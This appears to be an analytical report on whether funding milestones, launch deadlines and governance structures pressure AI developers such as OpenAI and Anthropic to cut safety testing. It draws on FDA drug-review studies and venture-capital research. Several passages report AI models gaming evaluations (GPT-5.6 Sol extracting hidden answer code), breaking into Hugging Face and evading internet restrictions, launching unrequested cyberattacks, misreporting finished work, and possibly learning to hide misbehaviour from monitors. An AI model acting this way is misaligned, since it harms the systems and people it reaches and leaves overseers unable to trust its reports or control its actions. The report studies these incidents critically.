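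Investors could also use milestones to make a company safer. For example, a contract could withhold money until an outside laboratory had tested a model, or pause a deadline while managers investigated a dangerous result. The public parts of these three deals contain no such terms, though the undisclosed parts might.

### What would show that a milestone changed a safety decision

Neither the filings nor the press reports on these deals connect a milestone with a decision about safety. This is weak evidence that milestones didn't affect such decisions, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI and Anthropic had to achieve and so couldn't have recognised a case.

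A convincing case would need a record of the target, its deadline and how close the company was to meeting it. Suppose an investor will owe a developer $10 billion if its revenue reaches a certain level by 30 June. In May the developer is 1 percent short, and it plans to release a model on 10 July after four weeks of tests. Managers then move the release to 15 June and cut the tests to one week. That would look suspicious, but they might also have been responding to a rival's launch. Messages in which managers discussed the payment while choosing the date would help to show whether it influenced them, as would records of how long the developer tested other models when no payment was at stake.

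Economists could look for a broader pattern by comparing companies that barely reached a milestone with the rest, as Caskey and Ozel did for earnings targets, but they would need many contracts. AI developers have three large deals with partly known terms. In one, Amazon paid early, and in another, Amazon itself had to meet the milestone.

Regulators could find out more about the targets. Listed companies have to file their most important contracts, though they can black out parts of them, and Securities and Exchange Commission staff sometimes ask about gaps. In May they asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing contract with Anthropic, as capefearadvisors noted. If they asked Alphabet or Anthropic a similar question about the $30 billion, they might at least learn whether the targets measure sales, computing use or the models' capabilities.

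## Does deadline pressure make safety testing worse?

A company with almost three years to reach a funding milestone has little reason to hurry, but a fixed deadline can make people rush even without pressure from investors. The best evidence for this comes from drug regulators, which have no shareholders.

### Drug reviews and the approval clock

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has promised to review most new drugs by a deadline. It had 12 months, later cut to 10, to review an ordinary drug and six months for an urgently needed one. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

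Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Deadlines clearly changed when reviewers made their decisions, with approvals piling up just before each deadline. For urgent drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and moved to month 10 after the deadline changed in 1997.

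It is harder to show that the decisions got worse. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that 14 percent of drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

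The FDA disputed the data at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA staff could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

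Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the comparison would be roughly 12 percent against 6 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researchers classified a few drugs, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

The 2012 paper, by Carpenter and new co-authors, covered 337 drugs over a slightly longer period. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for other drugs. If 5 in 100 other drugs received such a warning, about 15 in 100 deadline drugs would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but this figure is less reliable because withdrawals are so rare. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, co-wrote two papers that question the original finding, published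 in 2008 and 2017.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the risk management plan. A drug can deserve approval and still reach patients with the wrong dose or a missing warning. Officials are also more likely to be penalized for a missed deadline, which everyone can see, than for a poor label, which may take years to cause visible harm that nobody may ever trace back to the review.

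### The December rush

One objection to these findings is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often, and they may also be more dangerous. Evidence from dates unrelated to the review deadline helps answer this objection.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) counts drug approvals by month in the United States, Europe and Asia. December had 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea.

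No regulator in the study had a formal year-end target, as far as the researchers knew. The FDA counts its output over a year ending in September, so a quota would have produced a rush that month. Cohen and his co-authors think reviewers want to finish outstanding work before a break. In years when the FDA had approved few drugs by the end of November, it approved an especially large share in December.

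Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of side effects than drugs for the same disease approved at other times, in both the United States and Europe. In the American data, which separate serious cases, the excess included hospitalisations and deaths. Reports per drug were higher still in years when the December rush was bigger. The December drugs were no more novel than others, so they were probably not harder to assess. Companies also did not seem to time risky applications for a busy month, because drugs that were merely due for a decision in December had no more reports than usual.

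Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of deaths. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month had about 1,200 reports of side effects. If the December drugs each had 20 percent more, that would add about 18,500 reports. In the American data 7.6 percent of reports involved a death, which gives about 1,400 extra deaths a year. Under other assumptions the figure rose as high as 9,000. But a report names only a suspected cause, and popular drugs attract more reports. Controlling for American sales didn't change the pattern, but the number of deaths remains a guess. The researchers also point out that patients may gain from getting a drug sooner, a benefit they couldn't measure.

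Reviewers rushed without any investor pushing them, so an AI developer could not escape deadline pressure by staying private or finding more patient shareholders. For the same reason, proof that a developer had rushed its tests would not show that its investors were to blame. Money played some part in the fee-funded reviews, but not in the rush before Thanksgiving.

AI developers also differ from regulators in ways that could make deadline pressure either more or less harmful. A developer earns money from a release, which gives it more reason to hurry than a civil servant has. But it usually sets its own launch date and can move it, whereas the FDA could not move the legal deadline. A drug has also been through years of clinical trials before the review starts, so a hurried reviewer rushes the last of many checks. A new AI model may have existed for only weeks or months before its launch.

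### How long testers had, and who set the date

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week so it could launch GPT-4o that May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It unveiled the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and probably chose the date for that reason.

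In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and that some testers would have less than a week before the launch of its o3 model. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which is a fair point because a shorter test isn't necessarily a weaker one.

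The research group METR says it received GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release that August. This is only loosely comparable to the "days" of April because different groups run different tests, and METR did not examine whether GPT-5's aims matched what its makers wanted.

In 2026, outside testers complained less about how many days they had than about what developers let them examine. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Testing an earlier version doesn't protect anyone if the developer then changes the safeguards. Similarly, the mistakes in the FDA's hurried labels probably came in the last steps before approval.

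Testers had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a small group in June 2026. METR tested the final model and a version without safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. Even so, METR could not measure how capable the model was. Its usual measure is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the answer.

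| How METR treated the cheating | Length of task the model completes half the time |
|---|---|
| As a failure | About 11 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | About 71 hours, with a possible range from 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

METR (2026) considered none of these numbers reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. Another week of the same tests would have narrowed the ranges a little but not settled how to count the cheating. METR would probably have needed time to rebuild its tasks. METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, but METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

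The US government slowed the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to begin with a limited group of partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. When OpenAI made the model generally available in July, it called the testing in between its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but did not say how many weeks it lasted. For drugs, Cohen and his co-authors had proposed a "holding tank" in which regulators would re-examine those they had approved just before a holiday. A limited release serves the same purpose if the developer is still willing to change its mind.

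The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is harder to judge. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused some development for two weeks. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

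OpenAI revised its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after the launch. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere. Customers who started using the model on the first day did not have these caveats.

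On 28 September the AI Security Institute published a study that suggested the opposite. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different. But a model can learn to avoid the mistake its developer is looking for and still make similar ones elsewhere. The institute had also tested the model before its launch, but it is unknown whether more time would have let it find the same behavior by then.

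Nobody has published OpenAI's reasons for choosing 3 September. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 two days earlier, and both companies released new models on 22 September. The dates suggest they watch each other, but they release models so often that some launches will coincide by chance.

Extra time also doesn't help a tester who has no access to the model. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test later models before British officials. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister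 says*.

| Model | Where the date probably came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A rival: Google's conference was the next day | OpenAI released it after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3, April 2025 | Competition, according to unnamed sources | OpenAI released it; some testers had only days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's own plan, slowed by the US government | OpenAI released it to a small group, then to everyone in July |
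| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown; Anthropic had launched a model two days before | OpenAI released it and revised the safety report six days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | OpenAI's own calendar | OpenAI cancelled the release |

No public account of these launches mentions a funding date or a customer deadline. Amazon had paid OpenAI the last of its conditional tranche by the end of July, so that money cannot explain the September launch. The clearest pressure came from rivals, which OpenAI would still face if it had different investors.

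### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

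OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release the model. Its annual conference for software developers, where it has often launched products, was the next day. Anthropic, its main competitor for those customers, had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. OpenAI also raised money from investors in November, and a stronger model might have helped it do so. The model still wasn't on sale in October, so deadlines don't always determine when a model is released.

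However, OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it seems. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so customers already had a recent model to pay for. Releasing a less obedient model would also have been awkward after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to government websites. President Trump was due to meet the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, that Tuesday.

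The case also shows only how OpenAI responded to a bad result it already had. A deadline can do harm before then, by leaving testers too little time to find the problem. The FDA's reviewers, for example, presumably didn't knowingly approve drugs with wrong labels. For the same reason, a cancelled release is little evidence about the models that passed, such as GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the AI Security Institute reported unprompted attacks by that model.

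Cancelling a model's release removes the pressure that a launch date puts on testing, but the model can still do harm. Many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI used internally and never meant to sell. In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the contact within 15 minutes.

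### When a patch comes too late

Software companies often release products with known faults and repair them later, and an AI developer can do the same with some defects. If a model on OpenAI's servers gives customers false reports of finished work, OpenAI can stop the harm from growing by adding an instruction, retraining the model or returning everyone to the previous version.

Other harm is permanent. An update can't take back instructions a model has already given for making a weapon, and if an agent has broken into another company, that company's data may already be gone. A developer also can't repair copies of a model that people have downloaded. Drugs fall in between, since a regulator can add a warning or withdraw the product, but neither helps a patient who has already died.

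The distinction changes how much testing is worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, delaying a model that would add 10 percent to revenue costs about $130 million a week. Suppose another week of testing has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious defect that would otherwise reach customers.

| | A defect the developer can patch in ten days | A defect it can't patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the tests miss it | $20 million a day, or $200 million | $10 billion |
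| Average harm that the extra week prevents | $10 million | $500 million |
| Revenue lost by waiting | $130 million | $130 million |
| Is the week worth it? | No | Yes |

With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the defect would do more than $2.6 billion of harm. Releasing quickly and fixing faults later is therefore often sensible, and a team that has done this successfully many times may come to treat every defect that way. But nobody knows before the test whether it will find a defect above that threshold.

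A developer short of time could still choose which tests to protect. Checks on whether a model helps with weapons or attacks other computers need to come before release, while checks on whether it is lazy can continue afterwards. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of both kinds. After a launch, OpenAI could probably have corrected the model's false reports that work was finished, but it probably could not have undone everything an agent might do with outside tools without permission.

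Some defects go unpatched because nobody notices them. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR worries that if later models seem to misbehave less, they may have learned to hide it. It thinks no traditional pre-release test could rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI has agreed to have six specialists from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, work inside the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They will see training data, the results of training runs and unfinished versions of models, so they can look for problems long before launch. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has promised not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. The agreement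 covers only certain models and periods, and Apollo hasn't said when the work will begin.

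## Who can push an AI developer's managers, and towards what?

A buyout fund can replace a company's managers, and often does within months. Investors in AI developers mostly can't, because founders or a special body choose the board. Investors still have influence through things the managers need, mainly money, computing capacity and staff. Research on startups suggests that investors usually use this influence to favour growth.

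### Who holds the votes

Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders normally elect the directors with one vote per share. But founders control the typical startup's board when investors first arrive, and independent directors join after the second round of funding and hold the tie-breaking vote, according to Ewens and Malenko (2025), *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*. Growth investors come later still and may not want a seat. DST, an early investor in Facebook, decided not to take board seats (Broughman and Wansley 2023, *Risk-Seeking Governance*).

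Some founders keep control permanently by giving themselves shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 percent of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder has 53 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to the reporter Cory Weinberg. SpaceX created such shares for Elon Musk before it went public, so xAI's managers answer to him. At Alphabet, Google's two founders hold about half the votes.

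Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company, Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. New share issues can't dilute those votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports. Together the seven own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, going by the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those were worth about $141 billion at the listing price, less than a tenth of the company. Four founders with about 5 percent of Anthropic could therefore decide a shareholder vote on general matters.

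However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 so that the company would not focus only on making money for shareholders. It intends the trust to have five independent trustees with knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Weinberg, the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, own no shares and often attend board meetings.

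The trust's power has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees vote on certain special matters through another class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders' extra votes will end once most of them have left. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which stops anyone from replacing the whole board in one year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

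A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them, and OpenAI has no founders' share. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent, but Microsoft's stake did not let it choose directors. A committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model on safety grounds. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the reorganisation, so the two boards had little independence from each other.

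| AI developer | Who chooses the directors? | What can other shareholders do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority; the founders' votes decide the rest | Buy and sell shares, and vote with 49.9 percent; Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all of them | Decline to invest again |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Musk has the most influence, through shares with extra votes | Vote with ordinary shares, or sell |
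| Meta's AI work | Zuckerberg, with more than half the votes | Propose changes that he can vote down |
| Google DeepMind, within Alphabet | Google's founders, with about half the votes | Propose changes that the founders can probably vote down |

### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. None of the four represented investors, and they needed no shareholder's consent. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did.

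Venture investors, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, pressed the board to bring Altman back, and some considered suing. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and offered jobs to colleagues who followed them. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have continued similar work.

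More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him, signed it too. The board looked for an alternative. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a proposal that month to merge the two companies. By late Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

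Investors with no votes got what they wanted in five days. They succeeded mainly because the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made that threat believable. Many employees had money at stake, since nobody would have valued the company at $86 billion if most of its researchers were leaving. Loyalty to Altman and pressure from colleagues presumably mattered too, and the signatures on the staff's letter don't show which reason mattered most.

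It is less clear that the investors overrode a decision about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. On either account, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out.

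### Pressure without votes

An investor who can't vote can still refuse to invest again. Startups need new money often, and the median gap between funding rounds was 14 months in one study that Broughman and Wansley cite. If an existing investor declines to join a new round, other investors may suspect that it knows something bad about the company. Broughman and Wansley think this gives venture funds effective control of some companies even when founders hold most of the board seats.

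That threat is weak against a company with plenty of cash, as Anthropic had even before its listing. OpenAI is more exposed because it still depends on new funding. In November investors gave it only half the maximum it had sought, and at a lower valuation. They could evidently say no, but the reported disagreement was about price and size.

Computing suppliers had more power over Anthropic in 2026. In April it sold its own shares to Amazon and Google for $15 billion, though they would have been worth about $33 billion at the valuation other investors were offering. It may have given up the roughly $18 billion difference to secure scarce chips from the two companies.

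A supplier in that position could ask for other favours, such as early access to a new model for its own cloud customers. It has less reason to ask for a slower launch, because it earns money when people use the model. The long contracts that Anthropic has since signed probably weaken the supplier's leverage, because they oblige Amazon and Google to deliver capacity and Anthropic to pay for it.

Staff can push managers towards caution or towards speed. A group of OpenAI's employees left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, but it also gained a rival that it now races. Employees who own shares have a reason to resist a delay if it would lower the share price. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces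 their personal gain from a higher share price, although the charities will receive more if the price rises.

### Why venture funds might want founders to take more risk

The law professors Broughman and Wansley argue that many venture funds now want more risk than founders do, and that the two strike an unwritten bargain. They see this as nearly the opposite of the role economists have traditionally given venture investors, which is to sit on boards, watch founders closely and replace them if they fail.

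This is because venture funds tend to earn most of their returns from a few investments. In data from one large investor in such funds, about 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into 20 startups and 19 of them fail completely. If the last returns 60 times the sum put into it, the fund still triples its money. A startup that grows steadily to twice its original value makes little difference to the fund's return. Like buyout managers, the fund's managers also share in any profit but don't have to pay back any of a loss.

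A founder has only one company and usually can't spread the risk. Broughman and Wansley illustrate the conflict with a hypothetical startup that needs $20 million in two equal rounds. The founder can choose a cautious plan or a risky one, each with four equally likely outcomes. Each extra dollar is worth less to the founder than the last, so that four times as much money is only twice as good. The table shows their example, assuming that investors compete until they only break even on average.

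| | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sale prices | $12 million, $20 million, $25 million, $75 million | Nothing, nothing, $50 million, $150 million |
| Average sale price | $33 million | $50 million |
| **If investors hold ordinary shares** | | |
| Founder's average payout | $13 million | $22.6 million |
| Guaranteed sum the founder would find equally attractive | $10.7 million | $10.1 million |
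| **If investors hold preferred shares** | | |
| Founder's average payout | $12 million | $30 million |
| Guaranteed sum the founder would find equally attractive | $3.8 million | $12.7 million |

With ordinary shares, the founder narrowly prefers the cautious plan, although the risky one pays much more on average. Investors can change that by buying preferred shares, which in this example return their $20 million first and then give them a share of the rest. A sale at $12 million or $20 million now leaves the founder with nothing, so the cautious plan offers little protection and the founder chooses the risky one.

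Preferred shares encourage the founder to take risks but don't make those risks easier to bear, so a nervous founder might turn the money down. To win founders over, investors may let them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles, or find a respectable way out if it fails. Such promises are hard to write into a contract, so funds rely on a reputation for being "founder-friendly". Founders Fund, a venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has a policy of never replacing founders.

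As a result, the investors lose some supervision. In the example, a fund that could step in when the company was doing badly would add 10 percent to the company's value in those cases, or $1.25 million on average. The founder would lose personal benefits, such as the pleasure of running the company, worth $1 million on average. Supervision therefore adds more value than the founder loses, but a founder who badly wants to turn shares into cash may still choose the friendlier fund.

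People outside the bargain bear some of the risk without being paid for it. Broughman and Wansley say investors encourage strategies such as hiring people without vetting them, releasing unfinished products, neglecting compliance, and selling something illegal in the hope that its popularity will change the law.

The numbers are invented, and Broughman and Wansley accept that other numbers could give other results. Real trends support the claim that investors have become friendlier to founders. Venture investors controlled 37.3 percent of startup boards after the first large round in 2002 and 10.1 percent in 2017. In a study from the mid-1990s, 40 percent of founding chief executives had lost the job within 40 months. Among startups first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced theirs with an outsider within four years. Fiercer competition between funds could also explain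 these changes, and Broughman and Wansley think it partly does.

The theory fits an AI developer's early years better than it fits 2026. To return thirty times its November valuation, OpenAI would have to be worth $37.5 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year, so its latest investors can't reasonably expect that. But very large gains have come surprisingly late. Anthropic was already worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Observer, and its expected value at listing was about 24 times that.

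The theory also assumes a cautious founder, but the leaders of AI developers may not need persuading to take risks. Each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so even a 90 percent fall would leave each of them with about $2 billion. If founders already want to move fast, the bargain isn't what makes them do so, but it may explain why their investors don't restrain them.

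### Fraud at venture-backed companies

Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, tested whether venture funds supervise as well as people used to think. Using regulators, prosecutors, court records and news reports as sources, they identified 614 venture-backed American startups, founded since 2000, that had faced fraud allegations. The cases include some lawsuits that courts dismissed, often for procedural reasons, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

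A private company can mislead people for years before anyone notices, which makes fraud rates hard to compare. The study therefore looked at companies that had just listed, when regulators and investors examine all of them closely. It covered 4,094 companies that listed between 2002 and 2024 and counted shareholder class actions over deception that allegedly began within two years of the listing, excluding dismissed suits. About 8.6 percent of the venture-backed companies faced such a suit, compared with 3.4 percent of the others.

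Part of that gap reflects differences in industry, size and growth. After the researchers allowed for these, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54 percent of the average rate. It was clear from 2013 onwards but not in the decade before, which fits the spread of founder-friendly terms. To check whether investors had picked companies that were already likely to be sued, the researchers also compared companies from states with more and less venture capital available when they started, and the gap remained. But lawyers usually sue after a share price falls, and venture-backed companies may have more volatile shares, so some of the difference could reflect volatility instead of dishonesty.

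For their second test, Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 startups year by year and looked at when each fraud began. A startup was 88 percent more likely to begin a fraud when founders and executives controlled the board than when investors controlled it or shared control. The same pattern appeared within individual companies as control of the board changed. The baseline rate was only about 1 in 1,500 startups a year, so an 88 percent increase means roughly six more frauds a year for every 10,000 startups.

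The researchers say this second result is a correlation, and founders who plan to deceive may bargain harder for control. Still, the terms of the investment predicted fraud far better than the founders' age, sex, education and experience did. Fraud was also more common where investors had a right to more than their money back before founders got anything, as Broughman and Wansley's account of preferred shares would suggest. A revised version of the study covers 654 startups, and Dyck and colleagues report the same pattern.

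| Feature of the company | Difference in fraud | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives control the board | 88 percent more likely to begin | No, the trust elects most directors | No, the foundation appoints them |
| Shares with extra votes at listing | 80 percent more likely to face a suit | Yes | Not listed |
| One more investor | 8.4 percent more likely to begin | Many investors | Many investors |
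| Share of investors that are not independent venture funds is 10 points higher | 8.4 percent more likely to begin | Amazon, Google and the Singaporean state fund GIC, among others | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, among others |

The best-known result, the 88 percent, is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Outside directors fill most of the board seats at both, but a trust or a charity chose them, and the study compared control by founders with control by investors. The findings about companies with many investors are more relevant. Writing for the corporate governance institute ECGI, Dyck and his co-authors explain that with many investors, monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job." But the average startup in the yearly data had fewer than four investors, so we can't assume the effect is the same size at companies with dozens.

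Fraud also differs from selling an unsafe product because it requires deception. The researchers left out misconduct such as bribery and labour violations where nobody had alleged deception. In the cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought, investors were among the victims 89 percent of the time and the general public 6.5 percent. Frank, a startup that helped students, told JPMorgan it had about 4.25 million users when it had closer to 300,000, which cost the bank money but did not make the service dangerous. An AI developer could warn of the danger and still release a dangerous model without deceiving anyone. Anthropic, for example, has warned that its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people.

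Fraud and harm overlap when a company lies about safety. Theranos made false claims about its blood tests, and patients received wrong diagnoses. An AI developer that misreported the results of its safety tests would be similar. Weak supervision plausibly makes it easier to hide bad news of any kind, and that part of the finding could apply to AI developers. But the fraud rates don't predict how often a model will cause harm.

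### Companies that tried to keep a social purpose

Investors might change a company without deceiving anyone or forcing a vote. For *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, Aguirre (2025) spent more than five years studying six firms, including startups, their investors and their acquirers. She conducted more than 150 interviews and watched people at work. The startups had both social and financial goals, and she wanted to know why social goals tend to fade as companies grow.

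She argues that venture capital changes what people pay attention to. A venture fund, like a buyout fund, has to return cash within about ten years, so it needs its startups to be sold or listed by then. Startups that take venture capital have to show rapid growth, and their managers spend their days on whatever produces it. The social goal gets less attention, even when the founders still believe in it and the investors support it. The same happened with "impact" investors, who say they want social results as well as profit. They assumed that the social benefits would grow in step with the business, but often the benefits didn't.

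Aguirre introduces the problem through the example of Plum Organics, a baby food company that gave away a pack for each premium one it sold. Plum raised money partly from socially minded investors and became a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good alongside profit. Campbell Soup bought it for $250 million in 2013. Within a few years Plum had given up its certificate of social responsibility, and Campbell sold it at a loss in 2021. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, and Plum's case suggests that the legal form alone doesn't protect a company's purpose.

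Six firms are too few to show how common this is, and Aguirre says she aimed to understand how the process works. Without similar startups that took no venture capital to compare, it is also hard to tell how much of the change came from investors and how much from growth itself. But the process she describes doesn't require investors to have any votes, so Founder LLC's 50.1 percent would not stop Anthropic's managers from spending most of their week on revenue and computing contracts.

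Anthropic's listing has removed one source of pressure on its managers, since its early investors no longer need the company to arrange a way for them to sell their shares. Public shareholders will judge it every quarter instead. OpenAI still has investors waiting for a listing.

### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic argues that founder control lets the founders put safety first even when shareholders object. It told investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, which gives the argument some support. A fund that wanted a quick release could not dismiss Amodei for refusing.

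But keeping investors out doesn't remove the pressure from rivals, which was the clearest influence on OpenAI's launch dates. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to competitors if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Founders who believe that have a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors.

Founder control can also block shareholders who want more caution. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. Meta resisted, and Zuckerberg's voting majority meant that no shareholder vote could force a change. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. A widely owned company might have rejected the activists too, so this case shows only that protecting managers from investors also protects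 them from investors who are right.

A further objection to founder control is that it removes the close monitoring that probably made bought-out workplaces safer. But owners mostly monitor what costs them money, which may be why control by a fund did not protect nursing-home patients. Giving Amazon or a pension fund the power to replace Anthropic's managers would therefore help most with failures that cost investors money, such as a model that damages customers' systems. It would do less to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

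Anthropic relies on other monitors, including a safety and risk committee of its board, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic's committee for nominating directors to be independent, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her, though the trust has the final say on most seats.

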